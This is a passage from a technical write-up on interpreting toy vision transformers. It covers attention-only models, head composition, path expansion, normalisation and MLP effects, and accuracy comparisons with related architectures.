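- Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so large positive and negative values side by side nearly cancel on real photographs. A template can look dominated by fine noise that has little effect. Multiplying the template by the covariance matrix of real patches shows which patterns it responds to in practice.
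- Two heads can do the same job, so a weak template in one head doesn't show that the model ignores the pattern.

### Checking the formula against a saved model

The formula holds only if the model reads the class from the CLS token and has no layer normalisation. Joseph describes reading from CLS as the standard design for ViTs, and Vadi reported leaving out normalisation. The size of the saved file can't confirm that normalisation is absent, because a normalisation layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 parameters, or about 6 KB, which is too small to detect in the rounded 15.5 MB that Prisma-Multimodal lists.

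A more reliable check is to load a checkpoint, calculate the class scores of a few photographs from the templates and maps, and compare them with the model's output. If they agree to within rounding error, both assumptions hold. The parameter names in the checkpoint should also show whether any belong to a normalisation layer. These checks are worthwhile because the one-layer repository lacked a configuration file, so users may have to enter the settings themselves.

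If the model instead averaged all the patches' final vectors, the algebra would still be exact but much less compact. Every patch would have its own query, and the score between two patches would include the term $\mathbf{p}_i^\top \mathbf{E}^\top \mathbf{W}_{QK} \mathbf{E}\, \mathbf{p}_j$, so a 768 × 768 table would replace the single attention template.

### Comparison with BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019) built an image classifier on a similar principle in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. Their model, BagNet, is a version of the convolutional network ResNet-50 that processes small patches of the image separately. It calculates evidence for every class from each patch and averages it over the image.

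BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with patches 33 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches, it roughly matched AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The one-layer attention-only toy, which uses 16-pixel patches, gets 25%. A model can therefore add up evidence from small patches and be much more accurate than the toy.

The most important difference is probably how the two models calculate the evidence. BagNet passes each patch through dozens of nonlinear layers, so it can recognise an eye even if it is slightly shifted or has reversed contrast. The toy compares each patch with a fixed template. BagNet's patches also overlap, so an object cut off by the edge of one patch can lie wholly inside another. The training recipes differ too, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure only the value of deep processing.

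The toy's weights are more flexible than BagNet's, because its heads can concentrate on a few patches while BagNet weights every patch equally. The toy is also easier to explain. A researcher can see exactly how much each patch contributed to a class in both models, but can also use the toy's templates to see why, which requires further analysis in BagNet.

A model between the two would apply an MLP layer to each patch before the single attention layer. It would still be a weighted bag of patches, but the evidence from each patch could be a nonlinear function of that patch. In Prisma's full one-layer model, the MLP layer comes after attention instead.

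### Two layers and the three kinds of composition

Before the second layer, each token's vector is its original embedding plus what the four first-layer heads wrote to it:

$$\mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{x}_i + \sum_{h=1}^{4} \mathbf{r}_i^h, \qquad \mathbf{r}_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, \mathbf{W}_{OV}^h\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

A second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from these vectors, so Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition between heads.

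**Query composition** occurs when a first-layer head affects a second-layer query. For example, a first-layer head might add information to the CLS token that much of the photograph is blue, and the second-layer head could then attend to white triangular shapes, such as the sails of a boat. Without query composition, the second-layer CLS query would be the same for every photograph.

**Key composition** occurs when a first-layer head affects the second-layer keys. It can solve the goldfinch problem. A first-layer head makes every patch attend to its right-hand neighbour and record whether that neighbour is black. A second-layer head then adds 2 to a patch's attention score if the patch is yellow and 2 more if the first head recorded a black neighbour. A yellow patch with a black patch on its right scores 4, so it gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of a yellow patch without one, wherever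 it is in the photograph. Induction heads in language models use the same kind of composition.

**Value composition** occurs when a second-layer head passes on what a first-layer head wrote. Suppose that each patch attends to the patch beneath it in the first layer, and the CLS token attends to the bird's head in the second. The CLS token then receives information from the patch beneath the bird's head. The two attention heads together act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If $h$ is the first-layer head and $g$ is the second-layer head, the virtual head's pattern is the product of their patterns, $\mathbf{A}^{g}\mathbf{A}^{h}$, and its OV matrix is $\mathbf{W}_{OV}^{g}\mathbf{W}_{OV}^{h}$.

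First-layer heads can also act like a convolution. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head always attending to the same relative position acts like one position in a convolutional filter. Four heads that attend left, right, up and down, together with the patch's own vector in the residual stream, would form a cross-shaped filter. Yeh and colleagues found four such heads in a 12-layer ViT, but nobody seems to have looked for them in toy vision transformers.

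The weights alone give a first estimate of which heads compose. For key composition, Elhage and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{W}_{QK}^{g}\, \mathbf{W}_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}{\lVert \mathbf{W}_{QK}^{g} \rVert_F\, \lVert \mathbf{W}_{OV}^{h} \rVert_F}$$

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is large when the second head reads from the directions that the first head writes to. The value expected for random matrices of the same shape is then subtracted. Query composition uses the transpose of $\mathbf{W}_{QK}^{g}$, and value composition uses $\mathbf{W}_{OV}^{g}$ instead. A two-layer toy model with four heads per layer needs only 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 such numbers.

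Elhage and colleagues later corrected their own diagram of these numbers. To save time, their software had rearranged the matrix products, which preserves eigenvalues but not this norm. The original diagram showed key composition with a single first-layer head and almost nothing else. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also depended on a second head, which attends to the last several words. At a width of 768, a computer can multiply the full matrices, so the shortcut is unnecessary.

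### Where the expansion becomes unmanageable

With the attention patterns held fixed, each layer multiplies the token vectors by "one plus the sum of its heads". For two layers, the product is

$$(1 + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4)(1 + g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each of the model's 25 routes: one skips every head, eight pass through a single head and 16 pass through a pair. In general, a model with $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers has $(1 + H)^L$ terms. The next table sorts the paths of the attention-only toys by the number of heads on them, assuming four heads in every layer:

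| Layers | No heads | One | Two | Three | Four | All paths | Terms in one last-layer attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | – | – | – | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 16 | – | – | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 48 | 64 | – | 125 | 625 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 96 | 256 | 256 | 625 | 15,625 |

The matrices along any path through at least one head multiply into a single matrix, so each path still ends in a 16 × 16 colour template for each class. The two-layer model has 24,000 evidence templates and the four-layer model has 624,000. A program can sort them by magnitude, and many may be negligible.

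The number of terms in the attention scores, shown in the last column, grows faster because each score multiplies a query by a key, and both contain all the paths from earlier layers. In the second layer, the query and the key have five parts each, which makes 25 terms. In the fourth layer, they have 125 parts each, which makes 15,625 terms. Many of the terms also contain attention patterns from earlier layers, which change with every photograph, so the weights alone no longer determine the size of those terms. A researcher could plausibly examine 25 terms for each of the four heads in the second layer. With three layers, writing out every term is no longer a practical way to understand the model, even though the algebra is still exact.

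For deeper models, Elhage and colleagues measure whole groups of paths without listing them. Their procedure runs the model several times on the same input:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns, but keep every head's output out of the residual stream. Save those outputs and record the loss, a measure of the model's error. Only the path without heads contributes.
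3. Run it once more with the saved patterns, adding the head outputs saved in the previous run instead of the new ones. Paths with at most one head now contribute. Save the new outputs and record the loss.
4. Repeat the third step, which lengthens the longest contributing path by one head each time.

The differences between successive losses measure how much paths of each length matter. A four-layer toy model needs six runs in total. In a ViT, the path without heads starts from the constant CLS vector, so it predicts the same class for every photograph.

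In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer language model, paths through two heads (virtual heads) reduced the loss only a little, and single heads in the second layer mattered most. This rules out an important role for value composition in that model, but not for query or key composition, whose effects are already part of the saved attention patterns. The same experiment on the Prisma toys would show whether virtual heads also matter little in a ViT.

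### The softmax

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes every class score a linear function of the pixels, however many layers the model has. For any one photograph, a researcher can divide a class score exactly among the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, plus a constant. To do this, the researcher saves the patterns, computes the gradient of the class score with the patterns held fixed, and multiplies each pixel value by its gradient.

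However, this division doesn't show what would happen if the pixels changed, because the patterns would change too. In a one-layer model with one head, the full effect of a small change to patch $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{score}_k}{\partial \mathbf{p}_j} = A_j \left[ \mathbf{v}_k + (e_{kj} - \bar{e}_k)\, \mathbf{t} \right]$$

where $\bar{e}_k$ is the average evidence for the class, weighted by attention. The first term in the brackets is the effect with fixed attention. The second is the effect of moving attention towards or away from the patch.

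The second term can be larger than the first. In the worked example with the wing in the centre, the berry has a weight of 0.11 and its goldfinch evidence is −1, against an average of 2.32. If attention were fixed, making the berry redder would lower the goldfinch score at a rate of 0.11. The true rate is 0.47, because a redder berry also takes attention away from the wing.

### Layer normalisation

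Layer normalisation complicates the algebra less than it might seem to. Elhage and colleagues note that subtracting the mean is linear and that the learned scale and shift can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The only remaining step, dividing by the standard deviation, multiplies the whole vector by a single number.

In a one-layer attention-only model, normalising the tokens before attention would change a patch's score to

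$$s_j = \frac{\mathbf{t}^\top \mathbf{p}_j + m_j}{\sigma_j} + \text{constant}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the entries in that patch's vector. The template and map change slightly to absorb the other steps. Since $\sigma_j$ depends only on the patch's own pixels and position, the attention layer still treats the image as a weighted bag of patches. The score now measures how well a patch matches the template relative to the size of its vector, so a patch no longer gets a high score just for having strong contrast.

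A second normalisation, after the attention layer, would multiply the evidence for all 1,000 classes by the same number, so it could change the predicted class only by changing the size of the evidence relative to the constants.

The problem is worse with two or more layers. The first-layer heads change the standard deviation of each patch they write to, so each head's output affects the scale of all the others. Paths through different layers also go through different normalisations, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

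Elhage and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as an alternative. After training, it uses a fixed mean and variance instead of calculating them for each token, so it can be merged completely into the neighbouring weights. A toy ViT with batch normalisation would keep the exact formulas and might be easier to train than one without normalisation.

### MLP layers

With an MLP layer, the model's output is no longer a sum over patches, but part of the analysis still holds. In the full one-layer toy, the MLP acts on the CLS token after attention. The input to each hidden neuron is still a constant plus a weighted sum of evidence from single patches, so each neuron has four colour templates, one per head. If the hidden layer has 3,072 neurons, as in ViT-Base, the model has 12,288 templates. Each neuron's effect on the classes is its output multiplied by a fixed list of 1,000 numbers.

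The GELU function between the two causes the difficulty. If two patches each add 1 to a neuron's input, either patch alone would produce an output of 0.84, but together they produce 1.95, which is 0.27 more than the sum of their separate outputs. There is no unique way to divide this extra 0.27 between the patches. GELU also lets a neuron respond strongly to a combination of patches and hardly at all to each one separately, an ability that the attention-only version lacks.

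In the deeper full models, earlier MLP layers also transform the patches before later heads attend to them. A path through an MLP layer can't be reduced to a colour template, so researchers have to find another way to work out what the layer's neurons respond to.

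## What removing the MLP layers costs in accuracy

Removing the MLP layers lets a researcher write out a toy ViT exactly, but it also lowers accuracy. The measured drop depends on whether the models with and without MLPs have the same number of layers or the same number of weights.

### Models with the same number of layers

In Joseph's table, the attention-only model trails the full model in top-1 accuracy by 5 points with one layer, 7 with two, 11 with three and 16 with four. The gap widens because the full models keep improving as layers are added, while the attention-only models stall at 17%. The top-5 gaps are 8, 10, 16 and 20 points. Rounding could shift any of these gaps by about a point.

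With four layers, the attention-only model must misclassify at least 16 of every 33 images that the full model gets right. This limits its use as a simplified version of the full model, because for about half of those images it has no mechanism that produces the correct answer.

### Models with the same number of weights

The comparison at equal depth changes two things at once, because a model without MLP layers also has far fewer weights. For tokens of width $d$, an attention layer has $4d^2$ weights and an MLP layer has $8d^2$. A full model with $L$ layers therefore has $12d^2L$ weights in its blocks, and an attention-only model with $L'$ layers has $4d^2L'$. The two are equal when

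$$4d^2L' = 12d^2L \quad\Rightarrow\quad L' = 3L$$

One full block has as many weights as three attention layers, so the three-layer attention-only toy and the one-layer full toy both have about 8.6 million parameters. Including biases, their totals differ by 2,304.

The attention-only model gets 17% top-1 and 35% top-5 accuracy, and the full model gets 16% and 33%. Removing the MLP layers doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here, but the attention-only model needs about 8% more arithmetic per image because it compares tokens in three layers instead of one.

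Prisma's models allow only one such comparison:

| Parameters (millions) | Full toy | Attention-only toy of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 1 layer, 16% | 3 layers, 17% |
| 15.7 | 2 layers, 23% | 6 layers, not trained |
| 22.8 | 3 layers, 28% | 9 layers, not trained |
| 29.9 | 4 layers, 33% | 12 layers, not trained |

The attention-only and full models may not stay tied at larger sizes. The four-layer attention-only model has 11.0 million parameters and still gets 17% accuracy. Linear interpolation between the one-layer and two-layer full models gives about 18% at that size, so the attention-only design may already be slightly behind.

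The equal-depth comparison measures how much behaviour disappears when the MLP layers are removed and nothing replaces them. The equal-weight comparison tests whether a fixed number of weights is better used in MLP layers or in more attention. The one available pair is a weak test of this because a one-layer model is an unusually poor baseline. Its attention layer treats the image as a weighted bag of patches, a limit that three attention layers don't have.

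### The same comparison in language models

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues ran the test more carefully on language models. They trained a 20-layer attention-only model with 24 million parameters and compared it with three ordinary transformers, matched to it in depth, training compute or number of parameters. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The MLP layers in their ordinary transformers are larger relative to the attention layers than Prisma's are, so one full block has as many weights as five attention layers.

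| What is equal | Ordinary transformer | Its lead in loss (nats) | How much more probability it gives the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 layers, 87 million parameters | 0.470 | 60% |
| Training compute | 9 layers, 43 million | 0.263 | 30% |
| Parameters | 4 layers, 24 million | 0.0055 | 0.6% |

The nat is a unit of prediction error, and the last column expresses it as an average ratio of probabilities. The ordinary transformer's lead at equal parameters comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better only because the ordinary transformer's training became unstable near the end.

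The toys show the same pattern, with a large gap at equal depth and almost none at equal size. Two further results from Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest why the toys' tie at equal size is hard to interpret. At the smallest size in their study, the attention-only model was ahead by 0.045 nats, which they attribute to the ordinary transformer having only two layers. The full toy has only one layer, so its depth may have held it back too. The ordinary transformer's lead at equal parameters also shrank with training, from 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens of text to 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. If Prisma's models trained for only about 20 epochs, the attention-only ones may have had more left to gain.

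### dSprites

Vadi's dSprites models have the easier task of telling three shapes apart (a square, an ellipse and a heart). A program generates the images by varying six independent factors, as Prisma's model card explains. Joseph's README lists these accuracies, where guessing would score 33%:

| Layers | Full model | Attention-only model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 45.9% | 7.6 |
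| 2 | 99.6% | 68.5% | 31.1 |
| 3 | 100.0% | 77.4% | 22.6 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 0.9 |

On ImageNet the accuracy gap grows with every layer, but on this task it grows quickly at first and then almost disappears. It shrinks partly because the full models reach 100% and can't go higher, and partly because the attention-only models keep improving, with the fourth layer removing nearly all their remaining errors. Extra attention layers can make up for the missing MLP layers on this task, though it takes four layers to do what a full model does in two.

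The attention-only design looks more accurate than the full one at equal size. On dSprites, the three-layer attention-only model is 24 points more accurate than the one-layer full model, and the two are the same size if all the dSprites models have the same width and the usual MLP proportions. The four-layer attention-only model ($16d^2$ weights) also comes within half a point of the two-layer full model ($24d^2$).

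Removing the MLP layers may therefore not noticeably lower accuracy if the task is easy and the model is deep enough. For researchers who want an attention-only toy that solves its task, the four-layer dSprites model is probably a better starting point than any of the ImageNet models. It is less clear from the results why ImageNet is different. It has 1,000 classes instead of three, cluttered backgrounds, and objects that vary far more in appearance than a dSprites heart does, and any of these could make MLP layers more useful.

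Ndubuaku and colleagues offer one possible account. Their attention-only models did worse than ordinary transformers when the answer had to come from the weights, and better when the text contained it. On a science quiz that supplies a supporting passage, the attention-only model scored 74.2% and the ordinary transformer of the same size 66.1%. The researchers predicted that the gap in loss would widen to between 0.02 and 0.05 nats on web text dense with facts, then measured 0.040. An ImageNet model has to store what 1,000 kinds of object look like, while a dSprites model needs only three outlines. By analogy, removing the MLP layers should reduce accuracy more on ImageNet, but nobody seems to have tested this on images.

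Harder tasks don't always need MLP layers more. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) deleted the MLP layers from networks that pick out the part of an image matching a description. It tested standard, adversarial and compositional descriptions and found no consistent relationship between difficulty and the need for MLP layers. However, those networks start from features that a large pretrained model has computed with its own MLP layers, so they have less left to do than a toy ViT that starts from pixels.

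### Deep attention-only models on ImageNet

The toys stall at 17%, but much deeper models without MLP layers do far better. The main example is the Attention-only Transformer (AoT) that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied patch size.)

They derived the design from an assumption about tokens: each token should lie in one of several low-dimensional subspaces, with noise from the others mixed in. A layer should then move every token closer to its own subspace. If the columns of $\mathbf{Z}$ are the tokens and the columns of $\mathbf{U}_k$ span subspace $k$, the layer computes

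$$\mathbf{Z}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{Z} + \eta \sum_k \mathbf{U}_k\mathbf{U}_k^\top \mathbf{Z}\; \text{softmax}\!\left(\mathbf{Z}^\top \mathbf{U}_k\mathbf{U}_k^\top \mathbf{Z}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. This is an attention layer with a residual connection, and each $k$ is a head. The head projects all tokens onto its subspace, compares them there, and adds to each token a weighted average of the projections most like its own.

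In an ordinary head, the QK and OV circuits are two different matrices. In this formula both are $\mathbf{U}_k\mathbf{U}_k^\top$, so a head attends to tokens that resemble the current one in the head's subspace and writes that same content. This makes the head simpler to describe but limits what it can do. The attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ always equals the score from $j$ to $i$, so a head can't give high scores to the patch below without giving equally high scores to the patch above. Ordinary ViTs have heads that link patches in a single direction.

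Wang and colleagues prove that each layer increases the signal-to-noise ratio by a constant factor. The proof assumes that the tokens follow their model exactly, that the subspaces are orthogonal, and that the softmax cuts off small weights. These assumptions may not hold for photographs, and the ImageNet models use an ordinary softmax and learn their subspaces.

Two versions of AoT were trained on ImageNet. AoT-MSSA uses the shared matrices described above. AoT-MHSA uses ordinary attention heads and is the closest thing to a deep version of Prisma's attention-only toys.

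| Attention-only model | Parameters | Top-1 | Baseline | Parameters | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoT-MSSA | 22 million | 71.7% | CRATE | 39 million | 79.5% |
| AoT-MHSA | 15 million | 69.5% | ViT | 22 million | 72.4% |

CRATE (Coding Rate Transformer), a 2023 design by Yu and colleagues, also derives its layers from an optimisation problem. It alternates the same kind of attention with a step that uses a learned dictionary to make tokens sparse. This step replaces the MLP layer, and AoT has no such step.

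Wang and colleagues trained AoT-MSSA for 90 epochs on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then for 50 epochs on ImageNet-1k. They trained AoT-MHSA from scratch on ImageNet-1k for 150 epochs. For both models they used the Lion optimiser and data augmentation that included random crops and flips. They mention that layer normalisation can improve the results.

They conclude that MLP layers contribute "only marginal performance gains". A loss of 2.9 points might count as marginal, but 7.8 points is a lot on ImageNet. The ViT baseline is also weak. Beyer and colleagues got 78.5% from a ViT-Small after 150 epochs, about six points more than this ViT of the same size, so a better training recipe could widen or narrow the gap.

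Neither comparison holds depth or size equal. Wang and colleagues don't list the number of layers in their vision models, but it can be estimated from the parameter counts. The ViT has 22 million parameters, so it is probably a ViT-Small, with 12 blocks of width 384. Deleting its MLP layers would leave about 8 million parameters, but AoT-MHSA has 15 million, enough for 24 attention layers of the same width. That would match their language experiments, where the smallest attention-only models have 24 layers and GPT-2 has 12. If this estimate is right, AoT-MHSA replaced each MLP layer with an attention layer half its size and lost 2.9 points of accuracy.

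The evidence that these models are easier to interpret is thin. Wang and colleagues plotted how strongly the CLS token attends to each patch in the second-to-last layer of AoT-MSSA, and found five heads that pick out similar parts of objects in different images. They chose these heads by hand, didn't show the same plots for an ordinary ViT, and didn't disable a head to see whether the model's predictions changed. The model is also too deep to keep the mathematical advantage of a toy model, since 24 layers with even a single head each would give $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, routes from the image to the class scores.

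### Missing nonlinearity

One explanation for the toys' plateau is that attention can't transform a token's content the way an MLP layer can. An attention layer is linear when its attention pattern is fixed. Ndubuaku and colleagues also point out that a head's output is always a weighted average of its value vectors, so the head can select and mix what the tokens contain but can't produce anything outside the range of those vectors. If the input is a single token, that token receives all the attention, and an attention-only model without normalisation is linear however many layers it has.

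The softmax provides some nonlinearity. If yellow and stripes each add 2 to a patch's attention score, a patch with one of them gets about 7 times the weight of a plain patch, and a patch with both gets about 55 times. A head can therefore favour a combination of features. But the weight is a single number that scales the patch's whole value vector. A layer of the attention-only toy has four heads, and so four such weights for each pair of tokens, while an MLP layer with a hidden width of 3,072 applies that many separate nonlinear functions to every token.

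A 2026 follow-up to AoT gives this explanation some support. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, designed a variant called AoT-ADMM that adds a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between attention layers. The ReLU acts on each token separately, like an MLP layer, but has no weight matrix. They trained it alongside AoT and CRATE for 800 epochs without labels, on small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its output. These are the results for the largest models:

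| Model | Step that replaces the MLP layer | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AoT | None | 14.35 | 84.20% | 57.48% |
| AoT-ADMM | ReLU without a weight matrix | 14.36 | 88.88% | 63.54% |
| CRATE | Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 21.44 | 89.18% | 63.56% |

AoT-ADMM is about five or six points more accurate than AoT at the same size, and it nearly matches CRATE with a third fewer parameters. The dictionary's weights seem to add very little once the ReLU is there. However, besides adding the ReLU, AoT-ADMM carries two extra vectors per token from layer to layer and learns how to combine them. Bai and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the method from which they derived the whole design.

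In a simpler experiment with ordinary ViTs, they replaced every MLP layer in two pretrained models with a bare ReLU and trained the models further on CIFAR-10, partly to match the answers of a pretrained ViT-Tiny. The smaller model shrank from 5.3 to 1.8 million parameters, and its accuracy fell from 92.19% to 91.37%. The larger one shrank from 21.4 to 7.2 million parameters, and its accuracy rose from 93.58% to 93.67%.

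This separates an MLP layer's nonlinearity from its weights and suggests that a ViT can do without nearly all those weights on an easy task. It doesn't show that the ReLU is necessary, because no version lacked both the MLP layers and the ReLU. The pretrained weights and the teacher's answers may also have made up for some of the loss. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the result may be closer to a result on dSprites than to one on ImageNet.

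*Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that ViT-Base became slightly more accurate on ImageNet when neighbouring blocks shared MLP weights, and also when the MLP layers were narrower. Both versions kept 67.3% of the parameters, which implies that they lost about half of the MLP weights. An ordinary ViT evidently has more MLP weights than it needs, but these results don't show that it could do without MLP layers entirely.

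It would be useful to add a ReLU after each layer of the attention-only Prisma toys. This would add no parameters, so any gain in accuracy would come from the nonlinearity. The model would no longer reduce to colour templates, but its ReLUs would be easier to study than MLP layers because each one acts on a single number.

### Rank collapse

Another possible explanation is rank collapse, in which all the tokens become nearly identical. Once every patch has the same vector, it no longer matters where the CLS token attends. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that rank collapse happens very quickly with depth in transformers without MLP layers or residual connections.

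Repeated averaging in the attention layers makes tokens more alike. Suppose two patch tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives three quarters of its attention to itself and one quarter to the other. After one layer the values are 0.25 and 0.75, and after four they are about 0.47 and 0.53, so the difference has shrunk to a sixteenth of its original size. In a real model the process speeds up, because tokens that are more alike also get more similar attention scores, which makes the next average more even.

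A residual connection adds the average to the old value instead of replacing it, so the values 0 and 1 become 0.25 and 1.75. After four layers, the difference relative to the mean is still about a third of its initial size. A trained head can also add a negative multiple of the average, which pushes the patches further apart. As Wang and colleagues note, Dong and colleagues themselves showed that residual connections prevent the collapse.

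Ndubuaku and colleagues estimated that the tokens in their 20-layer attention-only language model occupied at least 173 independent directions out of 512 in every layer. Models with 48 attention layers also trained without trouble. Removing the residual connections raised the loss by 0.75 nats.

Prisma's toy models have residual connections and at most four layers, so rank collapse is an unlikely cause of their plateau. But they lack normalisation, which can also prevent collapse and which the language models had. Anyone with a checkpoint can settle the question by measuring how similar the patch vectors are after each layer.

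### Why the toys stall at 17%

The lack of MLP layers can't be the whole explanation, because AoT-MHSA has none either and reaches 69.5% with only 4 million more parameters than the four-layer toy. AoT-MHSA is probably much deeper, had a stronger training recipe, and may have used layer normalisation. These differences can't be the whole explanation either, because the full toys keep improving even though they are as shallow as the attention-only ones and also lack normalisation.

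The two explanations fit together if what matters is the number of successive nonlinear steps. An attention-only model has one step per layer, while a full model has two, one for attention and one for the MLP layer. With the steps equal, the accuracies are much closer than with the layers equal:

| Nonlinear steps | Task | Attention-only model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ImageNet | 2 layers, 16% | 1 layer, 16% |
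| 4 | ImageNet | 4 layers, 17% | 2 layers, 23% |
| 2 | dSprites | 2 layers, 68.5% | 1 layer, 53.5% |
| 4 | dSprites | 4 layers, 99.1% | 2 layers, 99.6% |
| 24 | ImageNet | AoT-MHSA (if it has 24 layers), 69.5% | ViT (if it has 12 blocks), 72.4% |

The exception is the four-layer attention-only model on ImageNet, which is six points behind. Without that result, a researcher might conclude that an attention layer is roughly as good as an MLP layer. The gap could mean that MLP layers matter more on a hard task, or that something went wrong in training the deeper attention-only models.

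Training problems are a plausible cause of the plateau. A four-layer model can do anything a three-layer model can, since its last layer can write zeros, so the plateau shows only that the fourth layer added almost nothing as trained, not that it couldn't help. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that their attention-only models depended on QK-normalisation, which rescales queries and keys before the model compares them. Without it, training failed completely at the learning rate they had chosen. Removing other components, such as the learned gates on each layer's output, didn't cause this failure.

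QK-normalisation keeps attention scores from growing too large. When one score is much larger than the rest, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a single token. Small changes to the scores then have almost no effect on the output, so the head gets very little gradient to learn from. This could make a toy model less accurate without making its training fail outright. The four-layer dSprites model shows that attention-only toys can make good use of four layers, but its training settings may have made such large scores less likely.

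Vadi's training logs and checkpoints should help tell these causes apart. If the four-layer model is much more accurate on its training images than on the test images, it has overfitted, and augmentation should help. If it gets about 17% on both, it has either reached the limit of what it can represent or stopped learning too early. If most heads put nearly all their attention on one token for most images, that would suggest the attention scores are the problem.

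The most informative new model would be a 12-layer attention-only toy, which would match the four-layer full model in size, at 29.9 million parameters. Training it with and without normalisation, and training a new four-layer full model with the same recipe, would show whether the tie at 8.6 million parameters also holds at this larger size. A 12-layer model would be too deep to write out by hand, but its accuracy would help researchers decide whether shallow attention-only models are worth improving or whether such models need MLP layers to classify photographs well.

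## What experiments on small vision transformers have found

Few findings on toy ViTs have been published so far. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the software library, presents the toys, but its own experiments use full-size models. No published paper seems to report an experiment on any of the nine ImageNet toys.

Most interpretability work on ViTs uses larger models. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls the field "still emerging", and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searches for circuits in trained ViTs. Findings on small or simplified ViTs come mainly from proofs about one-layer models and experiments that restrict how the patches of a 12-layer ViT exchange information.

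### The search for visual induction heads

It isn't clear what would count as an induction head in vision. In a language model, an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current word and uses the word after it to predict what comes next. In a photograph, a patch has up to eight neighbours, and none of them is the next one in a sequence. An image classifier also has nothing to predict at each patch, because every patch is already part of its input.

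The definition would fit better if the model had to fill in missing patches. If a photograph showed two identical fence posts and the patch to the right of the second were hidden, a head could find the first post and copy information from the patch to its right. Joseph suggests that masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches, may develop different circuits from classifiers. The Prisma team planned toy ViTs with a reconstruction objective, but Joseph's README lists them as still to be trained. Joseph also suggests making a ViT's attention run in one direction only, as in a language model, which would give the patches an order.

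Prisma also includes a synthetic induction dataset, which Joseph uses in the README to demonstrate how to train a ViT. The dataset's images contain horizontal and vertical patterns such as AAAA, ABAB and ABBA. The README lists accuracies for ImageNet and dSprites but not for this dataset, and there doesn't seem to be a published analysis of a model trained on it.

Telling such patterns apart is a useful test because it can require a model to compare patches. Suppose A and B are a dark and a light patch, in either order, and the rest of the image is blank. ABAB can then be dark-light-dark-light or light-dark-light-dark. Each of the four positions is dark in one version and light in the other, and the same is true of ABBA, so no single patch is enough to identify the pattern.

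A one-layer attention-only model with a single head can't classify all four images correctly. Take the difference between its scores for ABAB and ABBA, and multiply it by the denominator of the softmax, $Z$, which is always positive. The result is a constant plus one number for each patch:

$$Z\,(\text{score}_{ABAB} - \text{score}_{ABBA}) = c + \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{p}_j)$$

This quantity has the same total over the two ABAB images as over the two ABBA images, because both pairs contain the same patches at the same positions. But in a correct model, the total would be positive for the ABAB pair and negative for the ABBA pair. The argument doesn't rule out a model with four heads, because each head has its own denominator. With a second layer, the model can compare patches with each other before the CLS token attends to them.

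A replication included by Olsson and colleagues shows how to test a candidate visual induction head. Adam Scherlis, of Redwood Research, replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer language models with simple rules. For the first-layer head, a rule of attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by disabling the head. For the induction head, a rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The same test would work on a ViT head with a rule such as "attend to the patches most similar to this one".

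### A head that marks repeated patches

The closest result to visual induction comes from Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*. Murphy trained versions of ViT-Tiny, with 12 blocks of three heads each, on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Before a head's output reaches the residual stream, a small network turns it into a noisy code, and a second network turns the code back into an output. Training minimises

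$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum \text{KL}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. KL measures, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), how far each code departs from a fixed random distribution, which puts an upper limit on the information the code can carry. The parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, so when $\beta$ is high, a head transmits information only if this improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

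Without any attention, the model reached 69.2% top-1 accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an unmodified ViT-Tiny. Sending about one nat for every ten patches gained one or two of the missing nine points, and sending about one nat per patch gained roughly two more. The number of active heads fell sharply as the price rose:

| Price of information ($\beta$) | Active heads, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36 |
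| 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 |

A head counts as active here if it sends more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch in the validation set.

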